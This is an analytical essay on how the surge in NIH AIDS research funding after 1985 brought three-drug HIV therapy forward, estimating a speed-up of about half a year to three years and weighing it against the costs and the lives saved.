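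The organisers stopped the trial early, in February 1997, because the difference was already clear. Scott Hammer and his colleagues reported that 6 per cent of the three-drug group had developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 per cent of the two-drug group. About 8 people (1.4 per cent) died in the three-drug group and about 18 (3.1 per cent) in the two-drug group. Because so few people died, the evidence on deaths alone was much weaker than the evidence on AIDS and death combined, though both favoured three drugs.

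| Trial | Sponsor | Patients | Treatments compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck 035 | Merck | 97, all previously on AZT | Indinavir, AZT with 3TC, or all three | Viral load below 500 copies at 24 weeks in 43%, 0% and 90% |
| Abbott's survival trial | Abbott | 1,090 with advanced disease | Ritonavir or placebo, added to existing treatment | Deaths nearly halved |
| ACTG 320 | NIAID | 1,156 with up to 200 CD4 cells | AZT and 3TC, with or without indinavir | AIDS or death in 6% with indinavir and 11% without |

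The two company trials produced their results before doctors began using three drugs widely, and the public trial, ACTG 320, did so afterwards. By the summer of 1996, Delaney writes, two nucleoside drugs with a protease inhibitor were already the state of the art. ACTG 320 can't have brought the treatment's arrival forward, but it gave doctors, insurers and governments much better evidence that the treatment was worth its cost and side effects.

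In 1996, official advice still lagged behind the research. *The long journey continues*, a patient's account in Positively Aware, recalls that the first International AIDS Society–USA guidelines, issued that year, recommended starting treatment with two drugs. It also recalls that people with HIV were afraid to believe the early reports about protease inhibitors because so many treatments had disappointed them. In July, researchers presented further three-drug results at the International AIDS Conference in Vancouver, and newspapers around the world reported them.

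### The fall in deaths

Deaths fell quickly once patients could get the new drugs. Frank Palella and his colleagues (1998) analysed the HIV Outpatient Study, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention funded. They followed 1,255 patients who had each had a CD4 count below 100 at some point and were treated at nine clinics. In early 1995 their death rate was 29.4 per 100 people per year. By the second quarter of 1997 it was 8.8, a fall of 70 per cent.

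National figures show the same pattern. US death certificates recorded 43,115 deaths from HIV in 1995, 31,130 in 1996 and 16,516 in 1997. Deaths fell by 28 per cent in 1996 and by 47 per cent in 1997, when many more people were taking three drugs.

Such figures alone can't show what caused the fall. Some patients had started taking two drugs instead of AZT alone, and doctors had become better at preventing the infections that kill people with AIDS. These changes probably explain part of the decline in 1996, since few patients had a strong protease inhibitor before that spring. But Palella's group found that deaths fell most among patients on the most intensive treatment, and ACTG 320, a randomized trial, had found a benefit. Together, these findings make it very likely that combination therapy caused most of the fall.

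The benefit depended on access to the drugs. In the HIV Outpatient Study, patients with private insurance were more likely to receive a protease inhibitor and less likely to die than those with public insurance. Isada reports that a protease inhibitor cost $360 to $660 a month in 1996, not including the other two drugs.

### Who deserved the credit

*Time* magazine named David Ho its Man of the Year for 1996. Ho directed the Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center in New York and had led one of the 1995 studies of viral dynamics. Many readers concluded that he had invented combination therapy.

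Delaney thought this was plainly wrong. Researchers had used drug combinations against tuberculosis since the 1950s and had been testing them against HIV for years before Ho became famous. Company chemists had made the protease inhibitors. Delaney argued that scientists got to run the best-known trials mostly because they had good relations with the companies that supplied the drugs. In a 2006 talk, *History of HAART*, he attributed the treatment to dozens of institutions and companies.

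Delaney was an activist with strong views about the press, and the journal published his article unchanged, as an opinion piece. The record still supports him on the main point. The 1995 paper by Ho and colleagues recommends starting treatment as early as possible and closely watching the first few days of a drug's effect, but it doesn't propose combining three drugs.

Ho's group made an important contribution by helping to show how active the virus was and how quickly a drug's strength could become clear. But Wei and colleagues independently reached nearly the same result and published it in the same issue. Without Ho's laboratory, doctors would probably have learned this at about the same time. The same may be true of other steps towards the treatment, since more than one group was pursuing several of them.

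### The forecast that treatment could eradicate the virus

In 1996 and 1997 some researchers hoped that the new drugs could cure HIV. Ho and Alan Perelson, who built the mathematical models, estimated how long patients would have to take them. The viral load fell steeply for the first week or two and then more slowly, probably because some infected cells lived longer than others. *Mathematical Analysis of Viral Replication Dynamics and Antiviral Treatment Strategies* describes a similar pattern in patients who took three drugs, the protease inhibitor nelfinavir with AZT and 3TC. The modellers calculated from the slower decline that three to four years of completely effective treatment could eliminate the longer-lived infected cells.

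The forecast received enormous attention. Researchers held an "HIV Eradication Meeting" the day before a major conference in early 1996, apparently the one in Washington. (Delaney places it in Vancouver, but he seems to have confused it with the July conference.) The researchers explained that an "undetectable" viral load meant only that the tests could no longer find the virus. Many reporters still gave the impression that a few years of pills would cure people.

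The calculation was reasonable for the cells it described, but it assumed that no important group of infected cells lasted longer. Scientists later developed tests that could detect a single copy of HIV RNA per millilitre. Perelson and Ribeiro explain that researchers using these tests found a third phase of decline, with a half-life of 39 weeks in one study and 69 weeks in another. After that, the viral load seemed to level off.

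Half-lives that long greatly lengthen the forecast. Reducing a million infected cells to one takes about 20 halvings, which would take 15 years at 39 weeks each and 26 years at 69 weeks. The latent reservoir, the resting cells that carry viral DNA without producing virus, is even harder to eliminate. These cells can divide to replace those that die, which helps explain why the reservoir lasts for decades.

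Researchers had partly anticipated this possibility in 1995, when Ho and colleagues listed latently infected cells as one possible source of the virus that remained during treatment, and Wei and colleagues warned that such cells might harbour resistant virus. But nobody had measured how long the latent cells survived, and a forecast of eradication depends almost entirely on the cells that take longest to disappear.

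The mistake gave patients a reason to start treatment immediately, under the slogan "Hit early, hit hard". If treatment would last only a few years, people without symptoms might reasonably accept severe side effects. Once it was clear they would need the drugs for life, starting early looked much less attractive. Researchers analysed large groups of patients in the late 1990s, and their findings later led British and American guidelines to advise many patients to wait. The US government's guidelines made this change in 2001. Delaney thought many people had started too soon. Guidelines returned to immediate treatment in 2015, after large randomized trials with newer and safer drugs showed that it kept people healthier.

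## Estimating how many years the funding saved

The speed-up is the date when effective treatment would have arrived without the surge in funding, minus the date when it did arrive. Treatment arrived at about 1996.2, since by mid-March 1996 American doctors could prescribe a strong protease inhibitor with two older drugs. The estimated date without the surge varies by years, depending on what we assume would have happened instead.

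### Which world without the surge

The actual funding can be compared with three alternatives. In the first, NIH never spends anything on AIDS. This removes much more than the surge, including NCI's finding in 1985 that AZT blocked the virus in the laboratory. In the second, NIH treats AIDS like any other disease after 1985, so its AIDS budget grows as fast as the rest of its spending, about 7.5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. In the third, Congress votes the same sums three years later.

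| NIH's AIDS money | Total for fiscal years 1986–1990 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| What happened | 2,212 |
| None at all | 0 |
| Ordinary growth from the 1985 level | About 400 |
| Same money three years late | About 590 |

(The last line assumes that spending stayed at its 1985 level for three years and then followed its real path from 1986.)

Ordinary funding growth is the best comparison for judging the surge because it removes only the unusual growth. The other two comparisons, a three-year funding delay and no NIH money for AIDS, answer different questions. If the money had come three years late, scientists could have done in 1991 what they did in 1988, so the treatment would have arrived at most three years later. Without any NIH money for AIDS, the delay could have been longer.

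We also have to assume how much companies, charities and other governments would have spent without the surge. The simplest assumption is that they would have spent the same amount, but some might have spent more to fill the gap. Others might have spent less, as Abbott probably would have if its scientists had not won an NIH grant.

### The critical path

Several lines of work had to finish before doctors could give three drugs with any confidence, and they ran side by side. The treatment arrived when the last of them finished. Suppose that each line finished at time t, and that without the surge it would have finished later by a delay d. Then:

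speed-up = max(t + d) − max(t)

Here "max" means the latest of the dates. In a simplified example, the treatment needs only a protease inhibitor, ready at 1995.9, and viral-load tests, ready at 1995.2. Without the surge, the drug would have come 1 year later, at 1996.9, and the tests 3 years later, at 1998.2. The treatment would then have had to wait for the tests, so it would have arrived at 1998.2 instead of 1995.9, a delay of 2.3 years.

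The two lines of work ran at the same time, so adding their delays to get 4 years would be wrong. The tests were also ready 0.7 years before the drug, so the first 0.7 years of their delay would not have held up the therapy. The combined delay is therefore shorter than the longer of the two delays, which is 3 years.

The same example shows that we can't divide the years saved neatly among the things the money paid for. Patients would have lost 1 year if the drug alone had been delayed, and 2.3 years if the tests alone had been delayed. If both had been delayed, they would still have lost 2.3 years, not the sum of 3.3.

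The answer also depends on the date chosen for each step. Research laboratories could buy viral-load tests by early 1995, but the FDA didn't approve one until June 1996 (1996.4). If doctors had needed an approved test, the tests would have been the last step to finish, with no slack, so the speed-up in the example would be the full 3 years.

The formula needs adjusting where one step can't start until another ends, since the delays then add up, and where one thing can replace another. Ritonavir and indinavir reached the market 12 days apart, so a long delay to only one of them would have made little difference to patients. There were also other routes to effective treatment. Harrington recounts that on the last day of the Vancouver conference in July 1996, four research teams presented six studies in which five different combinations had reduced the virus in the blood to undetectable levels.

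### Low, middle and high cases

Four lines of work seem to have been necessary for the combination therapy of 1996. The dates in the table below are documented, and the delays are judgements about how much later the work would have been done if NIH's AIDS budget had grown at the ordinary rate.

| Line of work | Ready | Slack (years) | Low delay | Middle delay | High delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
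| Strong protease inhibitor on sale | 1996.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Viral-load tests in research use | 1995.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Two partner drugs on sale (AZT and ddC) | By 1993.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Three-drug trials becoming the norm | 1993.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Date of treatment** | **1996.2** | | **1996.7** | **1997.7** | **1999.2** |
| **Speed-up (years)** | | | **0.5** | **1.5** | **3.0** |

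Suitable partner drugs were available well before combination therapy arrived. Many patients in 1996 took the newly released 3TC, but older drugs also worked. In September 1995 Abbott presented an early trial of ritonavir with AZT and ddC, both on sale by 1992. Harrington reports that viral load fell more than 300-fold and that the effect lasted for the study's 20 weeks.

The idea of combining drugs also came early enough that it did not delay the therapy. In 1989 David Barry, who had led the development of AZT at Burroughs Wellcome, was already predicting that patients would take two, three or perhaps four antiviral drugs.

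This leaves the protease inhibitor, which determines when combination therapy arrives in the low and middle cases. Roche and Merck paid for their own programmes, and in the low case the surge saved them only a few months, through the enzyme and laboratory methods that NCI scientists supplied and through better-prepared hospitals. Roche took about six years to bring saquinavir from the laboratory to the market. The middle case assumes that a shortage of trained doctors, nurses and trial sites would have made this stage a quarter longer, delaying the drug by 1.5 years. The high case adds another year for slower chemistry.

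Viral-load tests could have become the bottleneck only if they had been delayed by over a year more than the drugs, as they are in the high case. The four-year delay in that case is hard to believe because two companies developed the tests with different methods, but NIH money did help show what the tests were useful for.

The table treats the tests and the drugs as separate, but companies measured the virus to see whether their drugs were working, so a delay in the tests might have delayed the drugs too. But by counting deaths, Abbott showed within about six months that ritonavir prevented them. A company with a strong drug and very sick patients could have managed without the tests, so the high case may exaggerate their importance.

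The same judgements about the drugs give quite different middle estimates under the other two counterfactuals. If the same money had come three years late, the trials network would have been smaller in the early 1990s but still growing fast, so the delay would probably have been about a year. If NIH had never spent anything on AIDS, someone else would have had to show that a drug could block HIV. If that had taken two more years, and Roche and Merck, which both started in 1986, had waited for it, the middle estimate would rise to 3.5 years, because these steps come one after the other and their delays add up.

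### Comparison with hepatitis C and hepatitis B

Another way to estimate the speed-up is to look at how long scientists took to treat other viruses that cause lifelong infections, such as hepatitis B and C, which damage the liver and can eventually kill.

| Virus | Identified | First drug aimed at the virus itself | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1983 | 1987 (4 years) | Three-drug treatment in 1996 (13 years) |
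| Hepatitis C | 1989 | 2011 (22 years) | Cures without interferon from about 2014 (25 years) |
| Hepatitis B | By the 1970s | 1998 (about 20 years or more) | Drugs suppress the virus but don't cure the infection |

The hepatitis C dates come mainly from Dietz and Maasoumy (2022), in *Direct-Acting Antiviral Agents for Hepatitis C Virus Infection*. Before 2011, doctors treated the disease with interferon, a protein that stimulates the body's defences against viruses, but it had severe side effects and often failed. *Reporter Replicons for Antiviral Drug Discovery against Positive Single-Stranded RNA Viruses* describes interferon as the standard treatment from 1991 to 2014.

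Most of the 12-year difference between HIV (13 years) and hepatitis C (25 years) has explanations other than AIDS funding. The most important is that hepatitis C was very hard to grow. Researchers need infected cells in which to test drugs, and they had them for HIV within about two years. *Hepatitis C virus replicons* (Woerz, Lohmann and Bartenschlager, 2009) calls growing hepatitis C in culture a "notoriously difficult task". Companies could not screen large numbers of compounds until researchers developed the replicon, a piece of the virus's RNA that copies itself inside liver cells without producing whole viruses.

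Hepatitis C research also lacked the head start that HIV research got from work on renin and earlier retroviruses. Scientists proposed in 1990 that a particular protein copied the virus's RNA, and took six years to confirm it. They also had bad luck with an early protease inhibitor, BILN-2061. It sharply reduced the virus in patients, but its developers abandoned it after signs that it might harm the heart in animals.

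The disease also progresses more slowly. Dietz and Maasoumy cite an analysis in which 16 per cent of people had cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, after 20 years of infection. Untreated HIV usually led to AIDS within a decade, so patients, politicians and companies had more reason to hurry with HIV.

In other ways HIV was the harder problem. Patients have to take HIV drugs for life, whereas 8 to 12 weeks of treatment can now cure hepatitis C. But the hepatitis C researchers also had a more ambitious goal, and they might have succeeded sooner if they had only tried to suppress the virus.

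Hepatitis B is a poor comparison for a different reason, which is that its first antiviral pill was an HIV drug. Raymond Schinazi's team reported in 1991 that lamivudine (3TC) stopped hepatitis B from copying its DNA in cultured cells, according to *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B*. A successful short trial followed in 1995. *Discovery and Development of Anti-HBV Agents and Their Resistance* gives 1998 as the year of US approval for hepatitis B. (Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Antiviral drug discovery and development*, give 1991, which looks like the date of the laboratory result.)

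Without AIDS research, hepatitis B patients would probably have waited longer, so we can't use their wait to show what would happen without it. The same problem applies to hepatitis C, but less strongly. Its discoverers relied on enzymes from retroviruses, according to *The Inaugural Australian Centre for Hepatitis Virology Public Panel Discussion*, but most of the research they drew on for this was older than AIDS.

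### Comparison with other HIV drugs and with medicine in general

Comparing HIV drugs with one another is fairer, since they all work against the same virus and had much the same funders. *A 35-Year Review of Pre-Clinical HIV Therapeutics Research Reported by NIH ChemDB* (Jackson, Sumner et al., 2020) lists when scientists identified each possible drug target and when the FDA first approved a drug against it.

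| Target | Identified | First drug approved | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse transcriptase | 1984 | 1987 | 3 |
| Protease | 1986 | 1995 | 9 |
| gp41, which fuses the virus with the cell | 1987 | 2003 | 16 |
| Integrase | 1989 | 2007 | 18 |
| CCR5, a second receptor on the cell | 1996 | 2007 | 11 |
| CD4, the main receptor | 1984 | 2018 | 34 |

Scientists identified integrase near the height of the surge but took twice as long to turn it into a drug target as they had with protease. This is probably partly because fewer people worked on it until the 2000s. Chemists also knew far less about blocking integrase, because it had no equivalent of the renin programme that preceded the protease work. Differences of this size between targets make it very hard to detect a speed-up of a year or two from funding.

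Jackson and colleagues point out that the first drugs of each type took less than 10 years on average if they arrived by 2003, when NIH's spending on HIV treatments peaked, and 21 years if they arrived later. They add that the sample is small and the difference may have many causes. One reason is that a target from the 1980s could only fall into the later group if its drug took a long time, so that group would look slow even if funding made no difference.

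Protease inhibitors were developed much faster than is usual in medicine. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* summarises drug histories in which the time from the enabling research to the market ranged from 11 to 67 years, so the 9 years for protease inhibitors would be shorter than any of them. *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017) cites two more studies, one with an average of 25 years and the other with a median of 22.

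All these figures depend on the starting date. McNamee and colleagues count from when publications about a drug's target begin to grow exponentially. For drugs approved from 2010 to 2014, they find a median of 36 years to approval, of which trials and review took about 8. Protease inhibitors would look much less exceptional if we counted from the first research on renin or pepsin instead of from 1986. Speed also varies greatly with what scientists already know. Du and colleagues list nirmatrelvir, which blocks a protease of the COVID-19 virus, as approved in 2023, about three years after the pandemic began.

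The time drugs spend in human trials is easier to compare, because everyone roughly agrees on when it starts. *Trends in clinical development timeframes for antiviral drugs launched in the UK* (Ward, Hammond and colleagues, 2015) measured it for 48 antiviral drugs licensed between 1981 and 2014.

| First use | Drugs | Trials (months) | Review (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 26 | 55.8 | 11.8 | 67.6 |
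| Hepatitis C | 7 | 92.1 | 13.9 | 106.0 |
| Other viruses | 15 | 66.8 | 13.5 | 80.3 |

HIV drugs took about a year less to develop than drugs for other viruses, and nearly all of the difference came from shorter trials. The comparison covers so few drugs that chance could explain much of the gap. US figures cited by Ward and colleagues show a larger gap in the 1980s, when HIV drugs spent an average of 2.3 years in trials and other drugs for infections spent 4.2.

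A gain of one to two years in trials is close to the middle case above, but much of it had causes other than the surge. Regulators accepted less evidence for HIV drugs, and trials in dying patients finish sooner. Still, some of the gain must have come from the large NIH-funded network of doctors ready to run trials. The trial figures therefore suggest that money saved months at this stage rather than several years, though they can't show how it affected the earlier chemistry.

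### What the statistics can show

Jackson and colleagues also looked for a statistical link between NIH funding and research on HIV drugs. They used ChemDB, an NIH database of nearly 100,000 compounds that scientists tested against HIV between 1984 and mid-2018. For each year, they counted the compounds, targets under study, publications, patents, and references to targets within those publications. They compared these counts with NIH's spending on HIV treatments, in 2017 dollars.

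All four counts rose and fell with the funding (p < 0.01 for each). New drug approvals had no detectable effect on the counts, which suggests that researchers didn't lose interest as treatments accumulated.

This correlation does not prove that money produced the drugs. Funding rose from $18 million in 1984 to $768 million in 1994, but research on a new and deadly virus would have grown over that decade anyway. Any two things that rise together for ten years will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Statisticians usually deal with this by comparing changes from year to year or by removing the common trend. In describing their method, Jackson and colleagues do not mention either step or any time lag between funding and results.

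Research could also have increased funding, because when scientists find a promising target, they ask for more grants and Congress has a better reason to pay for them. The epidemic increased both research and funding at the same time.

The timing doesn't fit a simple explanation either. Three of the four counts peaked in 1998, five years before the funding did. In 1996, a year after the first protease inhibitor reached the market, 46 per cent of all compounds tested were aimed at protease. Much of the protease research in the database therefore came too late to produce the drugs of 1996, and some of it was presumably a response to their success.

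Knowing exactly how many compounds a dollar buys would not be enough to estimate how many years it saves. Patients in 1996 needed one good protease inhibitor, and a thousand more candidates would have helped only if the good one was among them and would otherwise have come later. To measure the effect of funding properly, we would need money that arrived for reasons unrelated to the science or the epidemic, and the dates at which particular drugs became ready. We do not have both for the AIDS budget of the 1980s. The ChemDB study does make it more plausible that funding increased the amount of research, which is a necessary part of any speed-up.

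### Would companies have done it anyway?

Roche and Merck began their work before most of the surge and funded it themselves, so the treatment might have come in 1996 anyway. Anthony Fauci, who became director of NIAID in 1984, took the opposite view in a speech in 2000. In *The AIDS Model*, he claims that the treatment would not have been possible if NIH had not put large sums into the field early and worked with industry.

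His best evidence is about scientists rather than companies. He remembers a meeting in the early 1980s of all 11 investigators whom health officials could find working on the disease. Virologists became interested once they had a virus to study, but successful scientists had no reason to leave their fields without a promise of support, and younger ones followed their mentors. In his first budget, Fauci asked for an extra $60 million, against the wishes of staff who worried about research on other infectious diseases.

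Fauci was defending his own institute's record and arguing for bigger research budgets, so we should discount his claim somewhat. "Impossible" is too strong, because Roche and Merck would still have had their chemists. But companies needed doctors who knew how to treat and test people with HIV, and most of them worked in universities and hospitals. Harrington, a critic of the trials network, says it often tested new types of drug because companies such as Roche and Boehringer Ingelheim lacked the nerve or the resources to do so. Bristol-Myers and Roche had also bought or licensed some of the partner drugs (ddI, ddC and d4T) rather than inventing them.

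The companies' independence is a good reason to reject the idea that the funding saved five or ten years. The funding could still have saved some time, because a company that pays for its own chemistry may have to wait for patients, trial sites and methods.

### Did the decisive money come before 1981?

The National Library of Medicine's *AIDS and HIV* quotes Harold Varmus, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on retroviruses and cancer, as saying that without the earlier studies of retroviruses, scientists would have been "many years slower" in finding out how to treat HIV. In RealClearHistory's *Connecting HIV to AIDS* (2017), discoverers of the virus describe how the ideas and techniques they needed arrived just before doctors identified the first AIDS patients. In recollections that NIH published, Robert Gallo calls this timing a coincidence and says it also misled him. He expected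 the new virus to belong to the same family as the human retroviruses he already knew, and he thinks this caused a delay of about six months.

Varmus is probably right, and the older research may well have saved more years than the surge did. But this doesn't make the surge less useful. We are estimating how much later the therapy would have arrived without the surge, and scientists would have had the same knowledge from the 1970s even if AIDS funding hadn't taken off in 1986. The older research matters here mainly because it explains much of HIV's lead over hepatitis C, which we might otherwise have credited to the surge.

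Early knowledge also seems to have made the surge more productive. McNamee and colleagues found that drugs spent 8.5 years in trials on average if research on their target had matured before the trials began, and 11.5 years if it hadn't. The same $2 billion would probably have saved much less time against a virus as unfamiliar as hepatitis C was in 1989.

### Did the activists' rule changes matter more?

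The FDA's faster reviews and accelerated approval saved up to about a year for some drugs. This is less than the 1.5 years the funding saved in the middle case but more than the half-year in the low case, and the reforms cost almost nothing by comparison. They also shortened the last step before the treatment became available, so saving a month in reviewing every protease inhibitor would bring the treatment forward by nearly a month. Saving a month on a partner drug that had been on sale since 1992 would not bring it forward at all.

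But the early stages of research usually take far longer than trials and review, so there is more time to save. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* gives an average of 41 years from the start of rapid growth in the relevant science to the approval of a cancer drug, and about 7 years for trials and review. A 10% cut would save about four years if applied to the whole 41 years, and about eight months if applied only to trials and review.

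This reply is weaker for HIV than it looks, because scientists had done much of the slow early research before the surge began. The late stages therefore made up an unusually large part of the remaining work, which favours the activists' case. Their rule changes quite possibly saved as much time as the growth in the budget. The two also depended on each other, since faster approval helped only if there was a drug to approve, and even a drug tested quickly couldn't help patients outside the trials until it was approved.

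### A range for the speed-up

Because of the surge, effective treatment probably arrived half a year to three years earlier than it would have with ordinary growth in NIH's AIDS budget. The best guess is about a year and a half.

It is fairly certain that the surge saved some time. NIH money helped build the trials network, train doctors, supply NCI's enzyme and laboratory methods, and show how viral load changed during treatment. It would be strange if none of this had saved even a few months. It is also fairly safe to rule out a saving of more than about five years, because Roche and Merck would both have had to stall for that long without the surge, despite having their own money, a known target and a large market.

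There is little evidence to show where in the range the true figure lies. The comparisons and the statistics fit a speed-up of one year about as well as a speed-up of three. The middle estimate also depends on the assumed delay to the protease inhibitors, which nobody has documented. Adding a year to that delay raises the estimate by a full year, and subtracting a year lowers it by half a year. Better evidence would have to come from the companies' own records of how much they relied on NCI's materials, how long they waited for trial sites, and whether their managers came close to cancelling the projects. Looking back, Harrington thought we would never know whether a sensible, directed approach to research could have sped up the discovery of protease inhibitors.

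## What the money bought, what it cost and what it failed to produce

If the surge brought effective treatment forward by about a year and a half, the American lives it saved were probably enough on their own to justify its cost. The margin depends on how long those patients lived afterward.

### The value of a year

The table shows what deaths among people with AIDS would have been if treatment had arrived a year later and the same decline in deaths had followed a year late. The death counts come from CancerNetwork's *Rate of Decline in AIDS Deaths Falls by More Than Half* and are higher than those from death certificates because they include deaths from any cause.

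| Year | Recorded deaths | Deaths with treatment a year later | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 49,351 | 49,351 | 0 |
| 1996 | 36,792 | 49,351 | 12,559 |
| 1997 | 21,222 | 36,792 | 15,570 |
| 1998 | 17,047 | 21,222 | 4,175 |
| Total | | | 32,304 |

*HIV surveillance* (2011) reports an average of 17,489 deaths a year from 1999 to 2008, so a one-year delay would have made almost no difference after 1998. The total extra deaths from that delay would equal the fall in yearly deaths between 1995 and 1998. Each further year of delay would have added the same number, as long as yearly deaths stayed at their 1995 level during the delay.

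AIDS deaths would probably have fallen somewhat even if combination therapy had arrived later. CDC's *1996 HIV/AIDS Trends Provide Evidence of Success in HIV Prevention and Treatment* (1996) attributed the first decline partly to a slowing epidemic and partly to treatments older than the protease inhibitors. Survival was also already improving. According to CDC's *Epidemiology of HIV/AIDS*, 44 per cent of people diagnosed with AIDS before 1993 lived at least two years, compared with 64 per cent of those diagnosed from 1993 to 1995 and 85 per cent of those diagnosed from 1996 to 2000. Some of the earlier improvement is artificial, because the definition of AIDS widened in 1993 to include healthier patients. If a quarter of the fall in deaths would have happened anyway, which is a guess, a year's delay would have caused about 24,000 deaths.

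In a paper reprinted in NATAP's *HAART Increased AIDS Survival At least 13 Years; HIV Testing Should Routinized* (2006), Rochelle Walensky and her colleagues modelled survival and estimated that patients who entered care with AIDS in 1996 or 1997 gained an average of 7.8 years compared with no treatment. At that rate, 24,000 averted deaths represent about 190,000 years of life.

Most of those 7.8 years came from later drugs, which patients could take when their first combination failed if they had lived long enough. An earlier study with the same model estimated the gain from the 1996 treatment at only 18.5 months. If we count only those 18.5 months, a year's delay would have meant the loss of about 37,000 years of life.

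The model also gives a high estimate of the effect of a one-year delay. It estimates that care for Americans with AIDS between 1989 and 2003 saved 2.8 million years of life, many of them still to be lived in 2003. If doctors had adopted each new standard of care a year later, the total would have been 2.4 million. The difference of 400,000 years overstates the effect of delaying the 1996 improvement alone, because it includes a delay to every improvement since 1989. NIH's *AIDS Drugs Have Saved 3 Million Years of Life* (2006) states that NIAID paid for the study. Most of the study's assumptions were cautious, however, and relaxing them together raised the total benefit above 5.2 million years.

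### The break-even speed-up

In fiscal years 1986 to 1990, NIH committed about $1.8 billion more to AIDS than it would have with ordinary growth, or roughly $2.5 billion in 2000 dollars. This figure leaves out the next five years, when high spending kept the trials network going. Counting all spending above ordinary growth up to September 1995 gives $6.8 billion, or about $8.5 billion in 2000 dollars. This total is a little too high because it includes the institutes that joined NIH in 1992.

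The next table values a year of life at $100,000, which the economists Philipson and Jena (2005) use in their simplest calculation in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?* and describe as low. It also uses the middle estimate of 190,000 years of life for each year of speed-up.

| Speed-up | Years of life saved | Value | Research cost per year of life (narrow) | Research cost per year of life (wide) |
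|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 95,000 | $9.5 billion | $26,000 | $89,000 |
| Two years | 380,000 | $38 billion | $6,600 | $22,000 |
| Five years | 950,000 | $95 billion | $2,600 | $8,900 |

The break-even speed-up is the one at which benefits equal costs:

break-even = research cost ÷ (years of life saved per year of speed-up × value of a year of life)

| Years of life saved per year of speed-up | Break-even, narrow cost | Break-even, wide cost |
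|---|---|---|
| 37,000 | 8 months | 2.3 years |
| 190,000 | 1.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 400,000 | 3 weeks | 2.5 months |

Two corrections weaken the case for the surge. Patients needed expensive care in the years they gained, and if that care cost $20,000 a year, each year gained was worth $80,000 after paying for it. The benefits also came about a decade after the spending, so discounting them at 3 per cent a year reduces their value by about a quarter. Together, the corrections raise every break-even figure by about two thirds. On the middle row, the surge then had to bring combination therapy forward by nine months to justify the wide cost. The best guess of a year and a half easily exceeds that, but the low estimate of half a year does not. If each year of speed-up saved only 37,000 years of life, the surge had to bring therapy forward by almost four years to justify the wide cost, which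 is probably more than it did.

However, the calculation attributes all the spending to the 1996 treatment, when the money also paid for other things. In 1994 an NIH trial showed that AZT could prevent pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Walensky and colleagues put the risk of transmission at 25.5 per cent without treatment and 8.3 per cent with AZT, and estimate that treatment had prevented nearly 2,900 infant infections by 2003. Because the children were so young, this saved 137,000 years of life, worth almost $14 billion at the same value per year. As with combination therapy, the surge can be credited only with making the treatment available sooner, but even a short delay would have meant more infected infants.

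### Who received the benefits

Philipson and Jena estimated the total value of HIV drugs to Americans at nearly $1.4 trillion. They calculated how much longer people infected later lived than those infected in 1979, and how much income a person would need to give up the extra years. Patients and those who paid for their care received about $1.33 trillion of the total value after paying for the drugs. Drug companies earned about $63 billion before research costs, or 5 per cent of the net benefit.

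The estimate assumes that 40,000 Americans would contract HIV every year indefinitely, and more than two thirds of the total goes to people who had not yet been infected in 2000. It also attributes all the improvement in survival to drugs and uses average national income, although people with HIV tended to earn less. But the companies' share would be small even if the total were half as large.

Philipson and Jena concluded that innovators earn too little and that policy should let them keep more. Their finding supports public research funding at least as well. A company that expects to receive a twentieth of a drug's benefit will turn down some worthwhile projects, and the government can pay for those without raising prices. However, comparing the $1.4 trillion with the cost of the surge would overstate the return, because most of that benefit would have come anyway, somewhat later.

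### Whether AIDS received too much

Critics of the AIDS budget usually compared it with the number of deaths. In the late 1990s Ernest Istook, a Republican congressman from Oklahoma, complained that NIH spent $31,381 for each death from AIDS, compared with $4,525 for each death from cancer and $1,129 for each death from heart disease. Harold Varmus, NIH's director, replied that deaths are only one measure of a disease's importance and give little indication of where research is likely to succeed.

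Spending per death is a particularly bad measure for a disease that has just become treatable. NIH's AIDS budget for 1996, divided by the number of AIDS deaths recorded on death certificates in 1997, comes to about $85,000 per death. That figure had almost tripled because fewer patients were dying.

It also ignores age. Americans lost 432,000 years of life before age 65 to AIDS in 1987, the Institute of Medicine reported, compared with 246,000 to stroke, 1.5 million to heart disease and 1.8 million to cancer. The figures for the older diseases were fairly steady, but forecasters expected the loss from AIDS to reach 1.2 to 1.4 million years in 1991. If they were right, NIH spent about $600 to $700 on AIDS that year for each year of life lost, while NCI spent roughly $800 on cancer. This measure favours AIDS because it leaves out deaths after 65.

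The argument that a growing epidemic justified the spending was strong in 1991 but weakened as the epidemic levelled off. Gross, Anderson and Powe later compared NIH's spending with several measures of the burden of disease and found that AIDS was relatively well funded on all of them, as were breast cancer, diabetes and dementia. AIDS was not the only reason that spending didn't match burden. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011) reported in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* that in 1996 the best single measure, which combines early death with disability, explained only 39 per cent of the variation in funding between diseases. Carter and Gevorkian (2024) found hardly any relationship between funding and burden across 27 diseases, even after they left out HIV.

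Funders need to consider how promising the research is as well as the burden of the disease. Money may do more good if spent on a milder disease that scientists are close to curing than on a terrible one for which nobody has a promising idea.

### Average and marginal returns

The average return on AIDS research is its total benefit divided by its total cost. The marginal return is the extra benefit from the last dollar, which is what matters when Congress decides whether to raise or cut a budget. If the surge saved a year and a half, worth about $28 billion on the middle assumptions, at a cost of $8.5 billion, the average return was more than three dollars for every dollar spent. That average would be the same even if the first $4 billion produced the whole gain and the rest produced nothing.

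The NIAID grant that started Abbott's project cost only $3.5 million, while reviewers in 1996 thought that about a quarter of NIH's spending on AIDS trials had little to do with AIDS. Money that arrived in 1994 or 1995 could contribute much less to the drugs of 1996 than money from the 1980s.

Grant success rates give a rough idea of the marginal return. If reviewers apply the same standard everywhere, money should move towards a field until its weakest funded project is no better than the weakest in other fields. In 1989 NIH funded 34 per cent of approved AIDS applications and 27 per cent of others, so the last AIDS grant was probably somewhat weaker. By 1991 the Institute of Medicine expected both rates to be about 25 per cent, so there was no longer an obvious reason to think AIDS grants were easier to get.

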